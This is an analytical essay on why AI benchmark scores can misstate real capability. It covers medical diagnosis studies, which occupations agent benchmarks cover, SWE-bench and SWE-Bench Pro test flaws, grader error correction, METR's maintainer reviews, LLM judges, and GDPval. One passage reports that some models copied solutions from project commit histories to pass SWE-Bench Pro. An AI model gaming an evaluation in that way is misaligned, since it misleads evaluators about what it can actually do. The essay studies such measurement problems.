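The study is a limited guide to the present because its data come from August to October 2024 and its models are several generations old. A newer model may ask more questions before giving advice, which could close much of the gap. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario. A real patient would have more reason to be thorough, but would have no doctor's description to work from and might be frightened or in pain.

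The gap probably extends to trained users. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which language models improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. In both, the AI working alone did better than the doctors it was helping. An exam score is a poor guide wherever a person has to supply the facts or act on the answer, though it would be a fair one if the AI worked alone from a complete and accurate record.

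### Patients made of text

Exam questions include all the relevant facts from the start. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has to ask for them. It makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, describes the evaluation, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. A third model compares the final diagnosis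 with the published one on a five-point scale and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The researchers also add up what the tests would have cost.

One patient had been in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model gave a reaction to antibiotics as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 considered poisons available in a hospital, requested information about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer for $795. A multiple-choice question could not have shown this difference, because "hand sanitiser" would have been among the options.

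In the published study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. These are large margins in working out what to ask next, a skill that licensing exams hardly test.

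The doctors' scores are harder to interpret. Letting them look things up, as they would at work, raised their result by more than half. They also worked alone, whereas a general practitioner in a hospital would normally refer patients like these to a specialist, and the comparison included no specialist teams. Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the whole range of cases, and ask whether the system should be compared with a single doctor or an entire hospital team. The answer depends on what the system would replace. The individual doctor is the right comparison for a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialist within reach.

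Unlike real patients, the gatekeeper replies in clinical language straight from the file and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. It therefore removes the step where the British volunteers and their models went wrong. When the system asks for a test that the original doctors never ordered, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. This seems to work, since a panel of doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as possibly problematic, but the made-up results can only be as accurate as the model's information about the disease.

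The *New England Journal* cases include no healthy patients, so they can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who come to a clinic with tiredness have a serious illness. A system that detects eight of them but also flags 5% of the others would send about 50 healthy people for further tests. On a benchmark of only sick people, it would score 80%, the same as a system that detected as many illnesses with no false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that their cost estimates leave out discomfort, risk and waiting times.

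An earlier *Science* study, from April 2026, was closer to practice because it used real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to hospital. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model was given the incomplete information that doctors had at the time. But the hospital had already treated these patients, and the model worked from written records, so other people had examined and listened to them.

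Together, these studies strongly suggest that AI can do more than pass medical exams. The systems reason well about difficult cases and request useful information. Researchers still need to test whether patients do better when a hospital uses one. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

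Medicine and law are well studied because both have exams. Most occupations have none, so the evidence about them depends on which tasks benchmark creators choose to build. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared those choices with what Americans do for a living.

The researchers gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out several steps in an environment such as a web browser. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. To represent human work, the researchers used O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. It groups the occupations into 23 families, such as legal work, and separately lists 41 work activities that occur across occupations, such as analysing data. The researchers sampled about 10,000 tasks and had the language model GPT-5 assign each to the occupations and activities it involved. Human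 annotators agreed with about 90% of the assignments they checked. The researchers then added employment and salary figures.

The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management gets 1.4% of the examples and law 0.3%. The researchers classified 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, so a lack of computer-based work doesn't explain the neglect of these fields. Managers are also highly paid, so the mismatch is even greater when measured by total salaries.

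Two activities, "getting information" and "working with computers", dominate the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues put their shares of employment at 3.1% and 2.4%. These are not the percentages of workers who do each activity. The researchers weighted each occupation's workers by how important an activity is to their job, then compared all 41 activities. An even split would give each activity about 2.4%, so neither of the two is unusually prominent in work overall. Activities that involve other people, such as coordinating a team or resolving a dispute, hardly appear in the benchmarks, although most jobs include some.

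Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since benchmark creators favour work that they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically. Automated tests can check a program, but not a decision to close a branch office. Access also matters. Anyone can copy open-source code and experiment on it, but Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OCCUBENCH* that hospitals, customs offices and power plants run on private systems that outsiders can't experiment on, and where mistakes may be irreversible.

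The percentages are easy to overinterpret. Benchmarks don't have to mirror the labour market, because a field with few workers may need as many test tasks as a field with many. The legal share still comes to more than 50 examples, which could be enough to separate strong models from weak ones if the examples were good. The study leaves out benchmarks that only require a single answer, and Wang and colleagues note that many of the neglected fields have plenty of those. The percentages don't measure quality either, since a task can belong to law and still poorly represent a lawyer's work.

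The more interesting defence of programming benchmarks is that skill with software carries over to other work. An agent that can program can write a short script to reconcile two sets of accounts or sort 10,000 customer complaints. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that general programming benchmarks miss what is particular to each field. For example, an accounting script could run without errors and still count a refund as income.

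Results from Hu and colleagues partly support the defence. To get around the lack of access, they had a language model simulate the computer systems of 100 workplaces, from emergency triage to train dispatch, and tested 15 models on 382 tasks. GPT-5.2 came first overall and in six of the ten industries, so general ability matters a lot. The order below first place varied more between industries. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second in technology but sixth in transport, where Claude Opus 4.6 led. Small differences mean little, because each industry has few tasks and a simulated customs office contains only what a language model knows about customs offices. Still, a logistics company that relied on technology scores alone could easily have picked the wrong model as its second choice.

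A benchmark can cover a broader range of occupations without being huge. GDPval covers occupations selected for their economic weight. The 220 GDPval tasks that Wang and colleagues examined span 48% of the occupational families, compared with 13% for SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks.

### What small repairs leave out of programming

Coverage is uneven even in software engineering, the best-covered profession. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. For tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, the human fix changed five lines on average. Only three of the 500 tasks were estimated to take more than four hours.

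The selection rules explain much of this. Merged changes that come with tests tend to fix small, isolated faults, and screening out vague reports removes the cases where an engineer would have had to ask someone what the report meant.

A clinic might ask a software team for an appointment system that prevents double bookings. An engineer who talks to the receptionists learns that they double-book on purpose because some patients never turn up, so the stated requirement is wrong. The team then has to choose a design. Extending the clinic's old database would be quick but would make it hard to add a second clinic later, and no test run today can show whether that is the better choice. The manager wants to launch in March, the security specialist wants another month, and someone has to find a version that both can accept. After the launch, the system slows down every Monday morning, and an engineer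 has to keep it running while looking for the cause.

A SWE-bench task could come from this story only near the end, after someone has traced the slowdown to a particular function and written a clear report. By then people have settled the requirements, design and schedule, and have done most of the diagnosis.

Brand and Denain also see a benefit, since engineers can spend their time on design and new features if models handle the small repairs. They reject the complaint that tasks are too easy when the bug report suggests a solution, because real bug reports often do. Both points seem right. A high score is good evidence that a model can do a real and useful part of the work, but it doesn't measure how much of the profession the model can do.

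### A job is more than its tasks

Better coverage would not necessarily solve the problem. A model could pass benchmark tasks covering design, requirements and everything else in the O*NET description of a programmer and still be unable to do the job.

Suppose a system does every listed task perfectly but can't judge which ones matter. It has 40 requests and time for ten. Two are urgent, a payment fault that loses orders and a security hole, and each is worth 100 points to the company. Each of the other 38 is worth one point. If the system picks ten at random, it earns about 60 points on average. A person who fails one task in five but starts with the two urgent ones earns about 166 on average.

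The payment fault may not look urgent, as it might be reported in a polite note that a button is sometimes grey, below an angry message about the colour of the logo. Recognising its importance requires knowing things that aren't in the request, such as how many customers use that button and what happened the last time it failed.

Setting priorities can itself be treated as a task, and O*NET lists organising and prioritising work among its activities. A benchmark could have an AI pick the best ten of 40 requests. This would be useful, but somebody would first have to decide which facts to include, and choosing the relevant facts is a large part of setting priorities. The right answer also varies between companies and sometimes becomes clear only months later, so grading the choice is much harder than grading a repair.

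The thought experiment shows that we couldn't infer from perfect scores on separate tasks whether a model is good at setting priorities. It doesn't show that current models are bad at it, and a model with access to the company's sales figures and past incidents might do it better than a tired engineer. A company can also avoid the question by having a person choose the ten requests and give them to the system. The company would then get all 208 available points, but it would still need the person to choose.

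## Passing the grader and doing acceptable work

Even a benchmark with well-chosen tasks gives misleading scores if its grader makes mistakes. On a programming benchmark, for example, a faulty or unmaintainable change can pass every test, and a change that a maintainer would happily merge can fail one of them.

Three numbers determine how far these errors distort a score. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are truly acceptable, s the share of acceptable answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of unacceptable answers that it also accepts. The benchmark then reports a pass rate q:

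```
q = s × p + f × (1 − p)
```

Suppose 40% of a model's changes are acceptable, and 90% of those pass the tests, along with 50% of the rest. Out of 100 changes, 36 of the 40 acceptable ones pass, and so do 30 of the 60 unacceptable ones. The benchmark score is 66%, but only 36 of the 66 passing changes, about 55%, are acceptable.

Anyone who knows s and f can also work backwards from the score:

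```
p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.66 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.40
```

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and estimates s and f from a sample of answers that people also grade. The paper shows that the bias changes direction at a true rate of f / (f + 1 − s), which is 83% in this example. The tests overestimate the true rate for models below 83% and underestimate it for models above, so a model with 95% acceptable changes would score only 88%.

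The correction magnifies uncertainty because it divides by the difference between s and f. With 500 tasks, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which becomes 10 points in the estimate of p. If the grader accepted 80% of bad work, the margin in p would be 40 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning about graders that barely separate good work from bad.

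These errors don't change the rankings if s and f are the same for every model, but they do shrink the differences. In the example, a true lead of 10 points becomes a measured lead of 4. But suppose 45% of a second model's changes are acceptable, and its bad changes are easier to catch, so only 35% of them pass. It would score about 60% and rank below the first model, even though more of its changes are acceptable.

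### What maintainers would merge

METR first compared test results with a fuller review in August 2025. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the original developers' tests. The researchers then read 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

Four of those 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a task. One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. The model's version behaved exactly like the human one but included new code for counting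 characters, when the project already had a function for that.

The sample was tiny, the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. In March 2026 METR published a larger study that fixed most of these problems. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

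The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written any of the pull requests. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave a reason. They ignored missing tests, because nobody had properly prompted the models to write any.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 50%. In the main analysis, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any change that failed the benchmark's tests.

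After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest across the three projects. Even when METR counted every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, scores were about half the test scores.

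Dividing by 68% is the backward formula with s = 0.68 and f = 0. It treats the maintainers as graders who reject 32% of good work but never accept bad work. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a model with a raw rate of 34% would have a true rate of about 41% instead of 50%, and the gap would be wider than reported. The gap would be narrower if maintainers recognised an AI's style and judged its work more harshly, which METR can't rule out.

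The maintainers classified their reasons for rejection as poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures gave way to changes faulted only for code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved that quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. These distinctions matter to users because someone who needs a script for one afternoon can tolerate ugly code as long as it works.

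The evidence on whether the gap is growing is much weaker. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to be closing.

METR also converted both measures into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long.

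METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on AI's abilities. The models had one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after getting comments, and better prompts could probably fix many of the faults. The study also does not show that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. All five models are now about a year old or older. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, co-author Joel Becker thinks even a tenfold gap closes fast when AI capabilities double every three to six months. That seems plausible here, because the quality of the work can keep improving after a benchmark score reaches 100%.

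The study also allows a rough estimate of s and f for the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose that a model submits 100 changes, 60 pass the tests, and 30 of those are acceptable. Maintainers looked at a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. If the same rate holds for this model's 40 failures, one or two of them are good, which brings the total to 31 or 32 good changes. The tests then accept about 95% of good work and 44% of bad work, close to the invented figures in the first example.

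### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified seems to contradict this, because it found many tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

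OpenAI deliberately looked at the tasks most likely to have faults, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. One wrongly rejected solution in METR's 27 tasks is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 19%, so the two results don't conflict.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One of these comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of it. A user had reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state whether a value should be text, a number or something else. The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention that name, but the test file loads the function with this line:

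```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an error before it runs any test in the file. A model could make the diagrams work and still fail the task because it called the function `read_type_hint`, or because its solution didn't need a separate function. A maintainer would have no reason to reject either version.

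In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, a developer working on the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs in one pull request. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check for all three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

Because of these and other problems, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

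For this second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their reports judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two.

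But OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice as many as the agents did.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had pointed this out the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Its author used Claude to help audit 100 random tasks and found that lenient tests were among the most common faults. In one task, people should be able to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. Another task requires a wrong answer. The original project had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before the developers fixed it, so a model that programs the rule correctly fails.

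### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

Many of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro can still be passed, and some are too easy. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it could not have gone much above 70% if every broken task were impossible to pass.

A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. At most 69 of these could be tasks whose main fault was tests that checked too little, so at least 36 had other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. The agents found fewer broken tasks, and by their count the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

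A model can pass an unfair test by guessing what the developers would have done, often with help from the project's conventions. It may also have seen the original fix in training, or find it during the test. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, The Decoder reports. Passing in these ways raises a model's score without showing that it can do the work.

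Benchmark creators could make such problems easier to see. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially informative for SWE-Bench Pro. If a model scored 80% on the full set but 90% on the sound tasks, the broken tasks would be lowering its overall score, whereas a lower score on the sound tasks would mean the broken ones were raising it.

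### Why tests can be too strict and too lenient

Tests in a pull request check the specific change its developer wrote. They may therefore require details of that change and miss mistakes the developer didn't make. The same test file can reject a correct fix because it names a function differently and accept an incorrect one that fails on unusual input.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes by strengthening the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty repairs that still passed, so that the researchers could add tests to catch them. Thirty leading AI systems had produced 11,041 changes that passed the original tests, and 19.78% of these changes failed the stronger ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth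 place.

One of their examples concerns how Django passes a password to a database program through a setting that accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 AI-written changes passed without the conversion, but they would fail if somebody's password were stored as a number.

Stronger tests again raise the question of whether a failed change is faulty or the test is unreasonable. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked a sample of 90 Django changes that had passed the original tests, 60 of which had failed the stronger ones. They judged that eight of the 60 were correct and had failed mostly because the new tests required a specific detail, such as a function name or the wording of a message. They also found three faulty changes among the 30 that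 had passed both sets.

That left 55 changes they considered wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged whether the bug report required the behaviour the stronger test checked, and answered yes for only six and no for 32. No person repeated this classification, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but Yu and colleagues may well have counted some acceptable changes among the 19.78%. Stricter tests catch more bad work but also reject more good work, and you can't tell from a pass rate alone which effect is larger.

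The share of bad work that passes also depends on which model produced it. Claude 2 solved under 2% of the original SWE-bench, so nearly all its changes were bad, and the tests can't have accepted more than about 2% of the bad ones. In METR's study, around 44% of the models' bad changes passed. The main reason is probably that older models' bad changes were obviously broken, whereas newer models write changes that almost work. A grader's error rates measured on last year's models therefore need rechecking before an evaluator uses them to correct this year's scores.

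For models of middling ability, accepting bad work is probably a larger error than rejecting good work, because these models produce a lot of bad work. The strongest models produce less, and their remaining failures are concentrated in tasks with faulty tests. A model that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified fails about 96 tasks, not many more than the 82 in which OpenAI found serious flaws. Its score could therefore be too low as a measure of its ability to write working code.

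The same score can also be too low for one purpose and too high for another. Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 changes fix the reported bug, 80 pass the tests, and maintainers would merge 60. The test score of 80 is then 10 points too low as a measure of working code and 20 points too high as a measure of mergeable code. A safety team that wants to rule out an ability should worry about correct solutions that fail the tests, while a company that wants to merge changes without reading them should worry about bad ones that pass.

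### Expert judges and model judges

GDPval uses trained reviewers because experts can notice faults that no test covers and accept good solutions that nobody expected. But experts also disagree with each other. If the 68% baseline in METR's study reflected pure chance, two maintainers reviewing the same good change would reach the same verdict only 56% of the time.

The disagreement is probably less random than that. On average, the maintainers thought the human changes were 90% of the way to mergeable, so they seem to have differed mostly about the last details. Project standards may also have changed since the original merge. More reviewers per change would reduce the random part, but not the part that comes from different standards.

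Another approach is to agree on the standard in advance. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers write detailed grading criteria for each task. A change that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the other criteria it meets and their weights. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 45.5%. Changes can earn partial credit, so maintainers wouldn't necessarily merge 45.5% of them. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so independent checks of its criteria would be valuable.

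AI models are much cheaper judges. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review their 90 Django changes at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests, but had no internet access. The researchers told them to reject a change only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a significant functional defect.

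| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Accepting 45% of wrong changes is less poor than it sounds, because every change in the sample had already passed the benchmark's tests and the reviewers saw only the difficult cases. The reviewers could be useful as a second check after the tests. In the first example, 36 good changes and 30 bad ones passed the tests. If Opus then reviewed those 66 with the error rates in the table, it would accept about 34 good changes and 14 bad ones. The share of passing changes that were acceptable would rise from 55% to about 71%, at a cost of roughly eight dollars.

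The true error rates may be lower, because some of the 55 "wrong" changes might be acceptable. The stronger tests for 32 of them may have demanded too much, and without those 32 the sample is too small to establish that more effort helps. A model judge may also have memorized parts of the benchmark. In reviews where Opus seemed to rely on its memory of the official repair, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. Part of this difference could be because the cases in those reviews were harder.

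Evaluators can combine the two kinds of judge by having a model grade everything and experts grade a sample. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the model accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and gives a raw score of 30%. About 200 expert-graded answers are enough to estimate the true rate within a range of 10 points if the model has graded a very large number of answers. This is affordable for many benchmarks. But the method assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct, and the maintainers' 68% shows that this assumption can be doubtful.

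### Is maintainer approval the goal?

A merge achieves the goal of someone who wants to contribute to an open-source project, but the people who use and maintain the software want the change to do more good than harm. The merge shows only that someone who knows the project well expects it to. Researchers have begun to check what happens after changes are merged.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 AI-written bug fixes that maintainers had merged into Python projects. The researchers ran SonarQube, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, on each project before and after the merge. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new problem. Most of these problems, such as needlessly complicated functions, made the code harder to maintain. Some were serious, such as calling a function with the wrong number of inputs, which can crash the program. The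 researchers had no human-written fixes for comparison, and a SonarQube warning is only a sign that something may be wrong.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that projects later reverted 6.1% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin and 11.5% of those by people. Agents may get easier or harder assignments than people, so these figures don't establish which writes better code. They do suggest that maintainers accept some bad work, contrary to the assumption in METR's adjustment, although projects also revert changes for other reasons.

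Studies comparing how long AI-written and human-written code lasts after merging have produced conflicting results. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), Xia and Miller found that developers changed or removed AI-written lines about as quickly as human ones, but that changes to AI-written lines were more likely to be bug fixes. Another team found that human lines consistently lasted longer.

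Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects and tried 88 combinations of reasonable ways to measure how long the lines survived. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. That fell to three when the researchers accounted for single edits often changing many lines in the same project. The finding about defects also depended on how they classified the reasons for each edit.

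Even a perfect measure of code survival would be hard to interpret. A line of code may stay unchanged for years because it works well, because nobody uses the feature it supports, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

The value of a merge as evidence also depends on who will maintain the code. Maintainers object to duplicated functions and missing documentation because these make later work harder for people. METR has suggested that such faults might matter less if AI does that work, but considers this somewhat unlikely because tidy code seems useful to anyone working on a large project. Maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. A company that compares acceptance rates from 2025 and 2028 could then mistake a change in standards for a change in the models.

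## Self-contained tasks and the conditions of real work

Even a perfect grader judges only work done under test conditions. In most benchmarks, the model gets a single message with everything it needs, works alone and submits one answer. People who hire a designer or a bookkeeper usually start with a vaguer request, answer questions, look at drafts and change their minds.

Leaving these conditions out often makes the model look more capable than it is, because they are a large part of what makes work hard. But a test also takes away help that workers rely on, so some omissions lower scores. The table shows how omitting each of six conditions can raise or lower scores.

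| Condition at work | Usual substitute in a test | Why the score may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests | A complete written brief | The model never has to find out what the client wants | If the brief is still ambiguous, the model can't ask |
| Missing context | The relevant files and few others | The model doesn't have to search or notice gaps | It can't consult similar past projects |
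| Changing requirements | A fixed goal | The model never has to rework a finished design | Models can redo work faster than people |
| Colleagues | The model works alone | It doesn't have to coordinate or persuade | Nobody comments on a draft or catches a slip |
| Slow feedback | A grade on the finished answer | Work that takes months to prove itself is missing | The model can't adjust after early results |
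| Costly mistakes | A zero for every failure | A disaster counts the same as a harmless error | The model gets no credit for passing a doubtful case to a person |

The net effect depends on whether a model would ask about unclear requests at work. Suppose a model does a job correctly 90% of the time when it knows what the client wants, but 40% of the requests it receives have two equally likely meanings. It would get 72% of all jobs right if it guessed which meaning was intended, and 90% if it asked. Test creators who rewrite every request to be clear will measure 90%, which is too high for a model that guesses in practice. Those who keep the original wording but allow no questions will measure 72%, which is too low for a model that would have asked.

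Revision matters at least as much. If 40% of first drafts are acceptable and one round of comments makes half of the rest acceptable, a client who gives comments gets acceptable work 70% of the time. A test that allows only one attempt would measure 40%, and would also leave out the time the client spends on comments.

The cost of mistakes can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a correctly processed invoice saves a firm $10 and a wrong one costs it $300. An agent that gets 95 out of 100 right and 5 wrong loses the firm $550. An agent that processes 85 correctly and returns the 15 it is unsure about saves $850, although it would score ten points lower on most benchmarks.

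### GDPval

Some newer benchmarks bring the tasks closer to paid work, though they keep most of the test conditions. OpenAI's GDPval covers the widest range of occupations among them. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they built it:

1. They chose the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product.
2. Within those sectors they picked 44 occupations with high total pay and mostly digital work. An occupation qualified if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, after weighting for importance and frequency.
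3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a finished product, the "deliverable".
4. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and the writers revised it in response.
5. For grading, experts in the same occupation received the request and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked them.

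The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, as good as or better than the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Some of GPT-5's losses came from avoidable errors, such as stray black squares in over half of its PDF files. A prompt telling it to inspect its files removed the squares and helped raise its win rate by about five percentage points, so the original score understated what the model could do.

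Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Such disagreement pulls scores towards 50%. Leaving ties aside, experts would agree about 71% of the time if roughly a third of their verdicts were random. A model that truly matched the professionals on 10% of tasks would then score about 24%, and one that matched them on 87% would score about 74%. Real disagreement isn't random, because experts have different tastes, but mediocre work can still win some comparisons by luck.

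The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised an AI's style might have rated its work lower or higher as a result.

GDPval's main limitation is that every task is "one-shot", meaning the model gets the full context at the start and can't ask questions. When the researchers removed some of the context, the models did worse. GDPval also excludes work that requires confidential data, a company's own software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge, so it doesn't test several of the skills that an experienced employee has and a capable newcomer lacks. Scores on the tasks it does include rose quickly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was matching or beating the experts in 74% of comparisons,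 according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is built from jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. Its developers, the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*).

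Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's deliverable, and the time and price the freelancer reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape, with a new 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold.

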